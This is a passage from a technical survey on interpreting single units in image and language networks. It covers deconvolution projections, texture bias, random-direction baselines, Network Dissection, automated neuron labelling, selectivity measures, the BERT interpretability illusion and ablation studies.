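For a random selection of feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across a validation set of 50,000 photographs. They projected each one separately and printed it beside the image patch that caused it. They describe the second layer as responding to "corners and other edge/color conjunctions". In the third layer, some maps responded to textures such as mesh, and others to text. Some fourth-layer maps responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and some fifth-layer maps to whole keyboards and dogs in many poses.

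Showing nine patterns instead of one gives some idea of a unit's range, and the projections can reveal what the patches have in common. The patches for one fifth-layer map seemed unrelated until the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects. The pictures also exposed artefacts in the second layer of an earlier network, and Zeiler and Fergus removed them by using smaller, more closely spaced filters in the first layer. The share of photographs whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

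The projections are limited as evidence of corner units because, like other top-activating examples, they show only the inputs that activate a map most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus do not report how many maps appear to detect corners or how those maps respond to a single edge.

### What comes from the unit and what from the photograph

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that calculating the projection is the same as calculating the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, except at the rectifier. The gradient calculation passes nothing back through a unit that was off for this photograph, whereas the deconvolutional network discards negative values on the way down, whether or not the unit below was on.

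A hypothetical example shows why this matters for corners. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 1 from a horizontal-edge map, 1 from a vertical-edge map and −1 from a diagonal-edge map. A photograph contains only a horizontal edge, which gives the unit an activation of 2. The projection sends 2 to the horizontal map, 2 to the vertical map and −2 to the diagonal map, and rectification deletes the −2. The resulting picture shows a horizontal and a vertical edge, although the photograph had no vertical edge. It also doesn't show that a diagonal edge would have suppressed the unit. The gradient would have shown only the horizontal edge. The projection alone would suggest that the unit had found a corner, though a reader could notice the difference by checking the patch printed beside it.

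A projection can also make the opposite error and show the photograph more than the unit. Zeiler and Fergus noted that each projection resembles a small piece of the original image, because the switches come from that image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed the extent of this effect using networks with random weights. A random filter responds positively to a patch when it happens to point partly in the same direction as the patch. Adding many such filters together cancels their random differences and leaves a picture of the patch. Max-pooling keeps the largest response in each block, which is usually positive, so the switches mark places where a filter matched the image.

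Their experiments supported this analysis. In a small random network, the projection was noise without pooling, but adding pooling made the cat in the input photograph recognisable. In a random version of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, the projection reproduced fine details of the cat. That network had learned nothing, so a clear projection isn't evidence of a learned feature.

Training changes the projections, because trained filters remove parts of the image such as the background. But Nie and colleagues confirmed on 10,000 photographs that in a trained VGG-16, the projections hardly depended on which category's output unit they started from. They also altered a picture of a panda so that it looked the same but the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This barely changed the projection but greatly changed the gradient. They concluded that such projections partly recover the image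 and are in principle unrelated to the network's decision.

This criticism is strongest for output units, where the tests started. A projection from one second-layer map passes through far fewer filters, so it may depend more on that map's own weights. Making the same nine-picture display from the second layer of an untrained network would check this directly, but Zeiler and Fergus do not report doing so.

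Zeiler and Fergus also ran a check that changes the photograph and so doesn't rely on the projection being faithful. They slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activation of the most active fifth-layer map for each. Activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, which they took as validating their other projections too. For these maps, the drop is good evidence that the projection found the right place, but it doesn't show whether the map depended on the shape, texture or colour there. The result also doesn't automatically extend to the second layer, where a grey square would add four corners of its own. A more useful test there would be to cover one arm of a corner with something that blends into the background.

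The same experiment showed that the most active feature map can respond to a different part of the image from the one that most affects the output. In one photograph, the most active fifth-layer map responded to text on a car, but the network's confidence in the correct label depended most on the wheel. In another, the most active map responded to people's faces, but the label depended on a dog.

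Zeiler and Fergus also looked for object parts without using projections. They covered the left eye in five pictures of dogs and recorded which fifth-layer activations rose or fell, then did the same for the right eye, the nose and random places. The changes were more consistent from dog to dog for the eyes and nose (a disagreement score of 0.07 to 0.08) than for random places (0.11). The sample was small and the result concerns a whole layer, not a single unit, but it suggests that the layer represents eyes and noses as recurring parts.

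### Shape or texture

A network could have units for edges, corners and parts without using their arrangement to recognise objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) cite Zeiler and Fergus's projections as support for what they call the shape hypothesis, the view that networks build up object shapes step by step. They tested it with 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they computed the share that matched the shape for each network or person.

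People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures, so its architecture did not force the lower figure.

Geirhos and colleagues also report results for networks that can use only small image patches and can't relate distant patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, smaller than those of the 2007 study, the network's five best guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so recognising many photographs doesn't require assembling parts into a whole. The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 92.9%.

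These results are much stronger evidence against the last steps of the common account than against corner units. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. It can contain small shapes, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Corners can therefore be part of a texture, as the work on V2 also suggested. A network might detect corners well but use only their number.

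Later researchers have questioned how much we can conclude from the pictures with conflicting cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture usually fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises the shape score of an unchanged network about as much as retraining on stylised images does. Some of the apparent preference for texture therefore comes from the test.

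Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt large or small shapes, or smoothed the surfaces to weaken texture. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed |
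|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece of a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling the pieces leaves most corners the size of a 2007 patch intact. If ResNet-50 needed only small corners and textures, it should have performed better on the shuffled pictures. It seems to use structures larger than a corner but smaller than a whole object, which fits the idea that some units detect object parts.

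The evidence isn't decisive, because shuffling also adds ten long false edges to each picture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks. Smoothing at almost the same setting as in this test left about half of the texture by their own measure, so a network that kept 80% of its accuracy could still have been relying on the remaining texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with the original score. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate, clearer pictures of shapes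 and textures. The networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture on this test, so they can evidently recognise many shapes when the pictures are clear. The gap between the two figures doesn't directly measure preference, because the shapes and textures came from different categories.

Among newer models, CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, matched people most closely in the shuffling test, while the plain vision transformer did about as well as a modern ResNet-50. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture when the cues conflict, and that guidance from language shifts them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) increases reliance on shape by modelling the training images on how human vision develops. How far a network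 goes beyond edges and corners to the arrangement of parts therefore depends heavily on its training, and can't be determined from a display of its most active units.

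## Single units compared with random directions

A layer with 256 hidden units turns an image into a list of 256 activations. Most of the experiments so far have measured one entry at a time, but a researcher could instead take a weighted sum of all the entries. Each set of weights defines a direction, and a single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the others. Studying units one by one makes sense only if they are more informative than directions chosen at random.

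### Top images along a random direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two. (The paper's other result, adversarial examples, is better known: a change to an image that people can hardly see can make a network misclassify it.) Let φ(x) be a layer's list of activations for image x, and let I be a set of images held out of training. The usual way to read unit i is to find

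x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is just the activation of unit i, so x′ is the unit's top-activating example. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced eᵢ with a list v of random weights:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* compares single units with random directions by looking at the images with the highest or near-highest values for each. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, one unit's top images were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke. One random direction gave almost only 5s, and another gave 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, the top images also looked related to each other for both units and random directions.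 The paper concludes that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that most of the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

Szegedy and colleagues judged all of this by eye. They showed four units and four random directions from the digit network, without explaining how they chose them or how many others they examined. They did not count how often a row looked coherent, have the rows judged by people who didn't know which came from units, or run the same test on an untrained network.

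An untrained network would have been a useful control, because the top images for almost any direction v may look alike. Suppose images fall into groups with similar activations, such as the ten digits. An image's value along v is then roughly its group's average plus a small individual difference, so the top images all come from the group with the highest average, whatever v is. So a row of nine 5s may reflect how the images cluster, and doesn't show that the direction picks out a meaningful feature.

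### Scoring units against labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a count of interpretable axes. If interpretable concepts lie along most directions, as the 2013 result suggests, rotating a layer to a random set of axes should leave about as many interpretable axes as before. If training aligns concepts with individual units, the rotation should remove many of them.

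To count interpretable units, they assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The method scores a convolutional unit, meaning a whole feature map, in five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
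2. Set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region at or above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.
5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, and call it a detector if the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is intersection over union:

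IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the unit's marked region in an image, L is the concept's labelled region, and the bars give a region's size in pixels. The sums run over all images with at least one label in the concept's category, such as texture. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. To score a layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units that detect dogs add one to the score.

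A unit unrelated to a concept would on average score far below the IoU cutoff of 0.04. If it marks 0.5% of pixels regardless of the concept, its expected IoU is at most about 0.005, because the union is at least as large as the concept and only 0.5% of the concept falls in the intersection. A unit can still pass when most of its region lies outside the concept. For example, if it marks 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 3,000, an overlap of 154 pixels is enough, although about 85% of the unit's region is then outside. But a unit can also have a low IoU without marking anything outside the concept. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels and the unit's 0.5% lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.05. Changing the cutoff altered how many detectors Bau and colleagues found but not how networks ranked against each other.

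### What a rotation destroys

Bau and colleagues applied the method to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then applied a random rotation to the activations, so each new axis was a random combination of all 256 units. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell more as the rotation increased.

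The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. It also preserves the distance between any two images' activations. If f gives the layer's activations, g is the rest of the network and Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, then g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x)). In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones to check that a network can learn from rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

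An idealised case shows why mixing units lowers the score. Suppose n units each mark their own 0.5% of positions, equally strongly, and each matches a different concept perfectly. If a direction weights the units equally, its top 0.5% of positions are split evenly between the n concepts, and its IoU with each is 1/(2n − 1). This IoU is 1 for a single unit, 0.33 for a mixture of two, and 0.04 for a mixture of 13, which no longer counts as a detector. Real units score well below 1 on their own, so mixing fewer of them is enough to stop the direction counting as a detector.

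These results are compatible with the coherent rows that Szegedy and colleagues saw. In a random direction through 256 units, a typical weight is about 0.06, but the largest may be about 0.18. Suppose a unit for heads has a weight of 0.18, a unit for wheels has a weight of 0.15, and both reach activations of up to 100. The strongest heads then contribute 18 and the strongest wheels 15. If the other units add little, the top nine images can all show heads, while wheels appear throughout the rest of the top 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues found such a case in one rotated axis. Its top image patches made it look like a highly consistent head detector, but over the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

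Top images can therefore look coherent along many directions, even though units match named concepts much more often than random directions do. The 2013 observation is correct, but it doesn't show that units are no better than random directions. The 2007 corner study has no comparable baseline, because Lee and colleagues ran the angle test only on single units. Angles formed by random pairs of line directions fall in the range they counted more often than the units' preferred angles did, so random combinations of second-layer units might respond most strongly to angles in that range at least as often as single units do. Testing such combinations would show whether the preference for corners is specific to single units.

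Network Dissection uses far more images than a row of nine, but it measures only strong activations. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the 0.5% threshold, more units received labels for general concepts such as colours. One unit's strongest activations matched paintings and another's matched horses, but with a loose enough threshold the best label for both was brown. "Horse detector" therefore describes the second unit's strongest activations, while a moderate activation may indicate only something brown.

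### Why units can differ from other directions

A plausible cause of the rotation result is that each hidden unit applies its nonlinear function to its own total input, so the layer treats the units' axes differently from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and explains that this basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will. In the 2007 network, the logistic function and the sparsity penalty both act on each unit separately, so they encourage the same alignment.

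A change in training can weaken the alignment without harming accuracy. Bau and colleagues found markedly fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations. Its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. By contrast, three networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

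Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested the explanation in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) by training 180 image classifiers. They rewarded some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. Networks that matched the axes classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes work better with the nonlinear function. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025) that axes are also consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures, and between brains and networks. This gives some support for comparing single units with single neurons, as the 2007 study did.

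Single units can have only a small advantage over random directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model with the most similar axis in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, but they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers found.

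Random directions are also a weak baseline. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for better directions by running K-means on the activations in an early layer of ResNet-50 and treating each centroid as a direction. They scored each direction by the visual similarity of its top five images, measured automatically. The K-means directions scored higher than single units. The sum of two units usually scored lower than the better of the two alone, though a good fraction of pairs improved.

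The gap between K-means directions and units also appeared in untrained networks, so it can't be due entirely to what the network learned. The score depends only on top images, so it has the same limitation as the 2013 test. Sparse autoencoders search for better directions more systematically.

### How concepts change with depth

Zhou and colleagues also sorted units by type of concept in all five convolutional layers of the scene-trained AlexNet. The table covers only units with a written description that human raters accepted.

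| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Material or scene | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| All accepted units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colour and texture dominate the first two layers and objects the last three. This supports a general shift from simple to complex concepts, but not a separate stage of parts before objects, because units for parts first appear in the third layer, where object units already outnumber them by eight to one. Bau and colleagues also found no sign that units in the last layer detected textures or materials before objects during training.

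The table has no row for edges or corners because Broden has no such category. The labels were also least reliable in the early layers, where corner units would be most likely. Raters accepted the method's label for 37% of the interpretable first-layer units, compared with 71% in the fifth layer. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 82% and 91%. In one fourth-layer example, people described a unit as detecting windows, while the method labelled it "chequered". A unit that detects right angles might well get the same label, since a chequered surface contains many of them.

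### Labels beyond a fixed list

The method misses any unit whose concept isn't on its fixed list. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept that is hard to name and absent from Broden. A concept can also be narrower than the nearest label, so a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to count. Because the method scores units one at a time, it also misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly.

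Later methods draw labels from models trained on images and text. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them. CLIP-Dissect uses the image-and-text model CLIP to match a unit's activations with words. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise the images that activate a unit most. MAIA is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. INVERT and Linear Explanations choose labels from lists of concepts, and Linear Explanations fits its choice to the unit's whole range of activations.

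Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a large collection of images. In earlier human studies, raters had mostly judged whether a label fits a unit's top images. The team chose 100 random units from each of two networks and had crowdsourced raters mark which images contained the concept. Of the five labelling methods, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16 and the other three at about 0.12. At 0.19, the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the measured correlation somewhat, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot.

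The best method could only choose labels from a fixed list, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect could write any label. Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods based on language models did worse because they concentrate on the highest activations, which makes their labels too specific. Covering a unit's whole activation range therefore seems to matter more than being able to use any words. However, the researchers tested only late layers, where the list's object names fit well. Network Dissection did poorly in an automatic comparison they ran first, probably because its dataset, Broden, lacks concepts such as animal species.

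*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for a unit's label. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, for ten rounds. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were not in the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet categories.

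Pictures generated from the final labels almost always activated the unit more than other images, with an average area under the curve of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. But across real images, the correlation between the unit's activation and how well the label fitted the image averaged only about 0.05. The fit was scored by a second image-and-text model, so this correlation isn't directly comparable with the one from human raters. It was still higher than the correlations for the other three methods that Zaigrajew and colleagues compared.

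LINE is in effect activation maximisation with words in place of pixels, so a high score doesn't show what else activates the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that for a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, the search may optimise for only one of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that several common measures fail simple sanity checks on missing or extra concept labels. The failing measures include the area under the curve and any measure that uses only highly activating inputs.

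### Contrasts and experiments

Top images can also mislead because objects often appear together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit that responds to cartons but could get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. For each top image, they use a model such as CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than its average. A vision-language model then describes what the top images contain and the matched images lack. For this unit, the result was "carton".

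The same contrast could show whether a supposed corner unit needs both edges, but the similarity measure would have to be sensitive to small arrangements of lines, whereas Bouanani and colleagues used models that compare the general content of images. Contrast also can't provide a short label for a unit that has no single concept. Bouanani and colleagues note that only about 20% of units met the criteria for being explainable under FALCON, an earlier contrastive method, because many responded to several distinct concepts.

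An agent can create the contrast itself. The version of MAIA used for *AnyBottle* (2026) can view a unit's top images, generate new ones, edit them and measure the unit's activation on each, and it must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a second stage, in which the agent tests its explanation on new images with and without the proposed feature and starts again if the explanation fails. That system explains what a whole model relies on, but the same check would suit a single unit.

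In the crowdsourced study, MAIA's first run gave no description for about 10 of 100 units in one network and 20 of 100 in the other. Agents are also hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that explain how a network's components work together. Their conclusions appeared to agree well with human explanations, but closer examination revealed problems with the evaluation that this agreement had hidden. An agent that reproduces a published label such as "corner detector" may also reproduce any mistakes in that label.

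*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends automatic labelling to the brain. It describes neurons in macaque V1 and V4 in short phrases, using models that predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, the method proposes what excites it and what suppresses it, then generates images to test both. In V4, images generated from the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images did this for only about 10%. Suppression was harder to describe in V1. These tests cover only the extremes of each neuron's responses.

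## Units examined over more inputs in AlexNet and BERT

Researchers usually label a unit after looking at the few inputs that activate it most, so the label may not fit the unit's other activations. In the image classifier AlexNet, nearly all of one unit's strongest activations came from Monarch butterflies, but the unit was a poor guide to whether a photograph showed a Monarch. In the language model BERT, one unit seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

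### Why measures of selectivity disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked whether any hidden unit in AlexNet is selective for a whole class of objects. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then analysed 5,210 units from the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the two fully connected layers above it (fc6 and fc7). They compared several measures of selectivity, including these four:

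- Precision is the share of the 60 most strongly activating images that belong to a single class. Bolei Zhou and other researchers had used this measure in 2015, and called a unit an object detector if it scored above 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) is (μ − μ′)/(μ + μ′), where μ is the unit's average activation for one class and μ′ is its average for all other images.
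- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than any image from another class does.
- Maximum informedness comes from signal detection, the study of how well a signal separates two groups. For a given threshold, informedness is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of all other images below it, minus 1. The measure takes the class and threshold that give the highest value.

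These can conflict. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 photographs show zebras, and a unit responds very strongly to close-ups of stripes but more weakly to most other zebras and to fences, shirts and much else.

| Threshold | Zebras above it | Other images above it | Zebras as a share of images above it | Share of all zebras above it | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 58 | 2 | 97% | 6% | 0.06 |
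| High | 300 | 700 | 30% | 30% | 0.29 |
| Low | 850 | 9,900 | 8% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Just above zero | 900 | 29,700 | 3% | 90% | 0.60 |

The unit looks like a zebra detector from its top 60 images, 58 of which show zebras (a precision of 0.97), but at that threshold it misses the other 942 of the 1,000 zebras. A unit that ranked all 1,000 zebras above everything else would have almost the same top 60. Informedness peaks at the low threshold, where the unit finds most zebras but 92% of the images above the threshold show something else. Informedness can still be high there because these 9,900 false alarms are only 10% of the photographs without zebras.

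CCMAS fails in a different way. Many units have an activation of exactly zero for most images, so μ′ is small and the score can be close to 1 for several classes. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, which made up only 14% of them. Gale and colleagues also point out that a unit active for a single image would get a perfect CCMAS.

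In AlexNet, 1,487 of the 2,239 fc7 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08. This measure is strict because a single image from another class sets the threshold, and that image could be mislabelled or show a very similar object. But Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

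### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 had a precision of 0.98 and a CCMAS of 0.92. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, but these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection. The unit's average activation for a Monarch image was 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and its activation was zero for 72 of them.

The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, reached at a threshold that most Monarch images exceeded. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of all images above that threshold were not Monarchs, though their other figures imply at most about 98.7%.

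Much of this is because Monarchs are rare, making up only about one in 580 of the photographs. An image that activated unit 1199 above the threshold was still several times as likely to show a Monarch as one picked at random. The unit therefore carries information about Monarchs, but a moderate activation is weak evidence that one is present. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

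They acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. One intermediate standard they consider requires the unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold for its top 60 images, unit 1199 has 59 hits and one false alarm but 1,182 misses.

Gale and colleagues also used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them labelled as buses, to test units in two other networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the unit that best matched buses by Network Dissection's measure had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, although its average activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images. No unit they tested had more than 58 buses in its top 100. This comparison may be too strict, because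 ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else counts as an error. Network Dissection compares regions within images and would count that bus as a match.

### Synthesised images that people recognised

Gale and colleagues also made 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 units, using activation maximisation with an image generator. Five or six people judged whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common.

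| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" responses | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" responses | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those units, share where people's answer matched the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

People easily recognised objects in the pictures for output units, which were trained to represent particular classes, but seldom in those for hidden units. Even a recognisable picture did not reliably show what a unit responded to. For one conv5 unit, everyone saw an object, and the common answer was dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most did show a dog, but the class with the highest average activation was computer monitors.

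Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfectly selective corner unit would have counted as unrecognisable. The low figures for hidden layers therefore do not show that the units lacked a clear meaning.

### One BERT unit, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept the network fixed and changed the collection of sentences they gave it. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron.

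The BERT study used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in the question-answering dataset began with a date and described an event, while those in the novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Three people who each saw only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron quite different labels.

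To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. For each set, two annotators noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

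| | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one annotator found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in top sentences were rare in random sentences. But they were about as common for random directions as for neurons, so finding one is not evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. The samples are small enough that the study could easily have missed an advantage of 15 percentage points for neurons.

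The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. It isn't clear how many neurons this average covers, because the published counts seem to assign each of the 25 neurons to only one dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only BERT's 768 activations for that sentence. The four datasets therefore occupy different regions of activation space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one region to the next.

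The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences along almost any direction tend to share a topic or form. Clusters of similar digits could likewise explain the coherent rows that Szegedy and colleagues saw. To test this explanation in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other with how similar each one was to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010). This supports the explanation, but both overlaps are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show that clustering accounts for most of the effect.

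The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56. Unusual sentences also recur among the top examples. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left them out.

The researchers did find some directions with a consistent relationship to particular words. They sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and 1.9% in all four datasets, compared with 1.7% and almost none expected by chance. The most consistent words were mostly very common ones such as "can" and "is", which a person looking at ten sentences would be unlikely to notice.

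The result may not apply equally to hidden units in other networks. In image classifiers, units may match named concepts more often than random directions do because each unit's value passes through a threshold-like function. BERT's final layer doesn't apply such a function to each of these 768 numbers. But the warning about datasets applies generally, including to the corner units of 2007, which Lee and colleagues tested only on drawn shapes.

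### Whether the network uses a selective unit

Even if a unit's label holds in every dataset, the network may not rely on that unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says of the BERT study that testing a label on other collections of text can show that it fits only one of them, but that whether the model uses the direction is a separate causal question.

The usual way to investigate this is ablation, disabling a unit and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) fixed one unit's activation at zero for every input and measured the effect on the test loss, a measure of the network's errors on new images. They calculated each unit's selectivity with the formula that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS.

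Networks do not seem to depend mainly on their selective units, because removing those units did not do the most damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

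Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units or on a unit's optimal input, such as activation maximisation, may be misleading. They also warned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features. Corners appear in pictures of almost every class, so a unit that responded only to corners could have low class selectivity and still be important.

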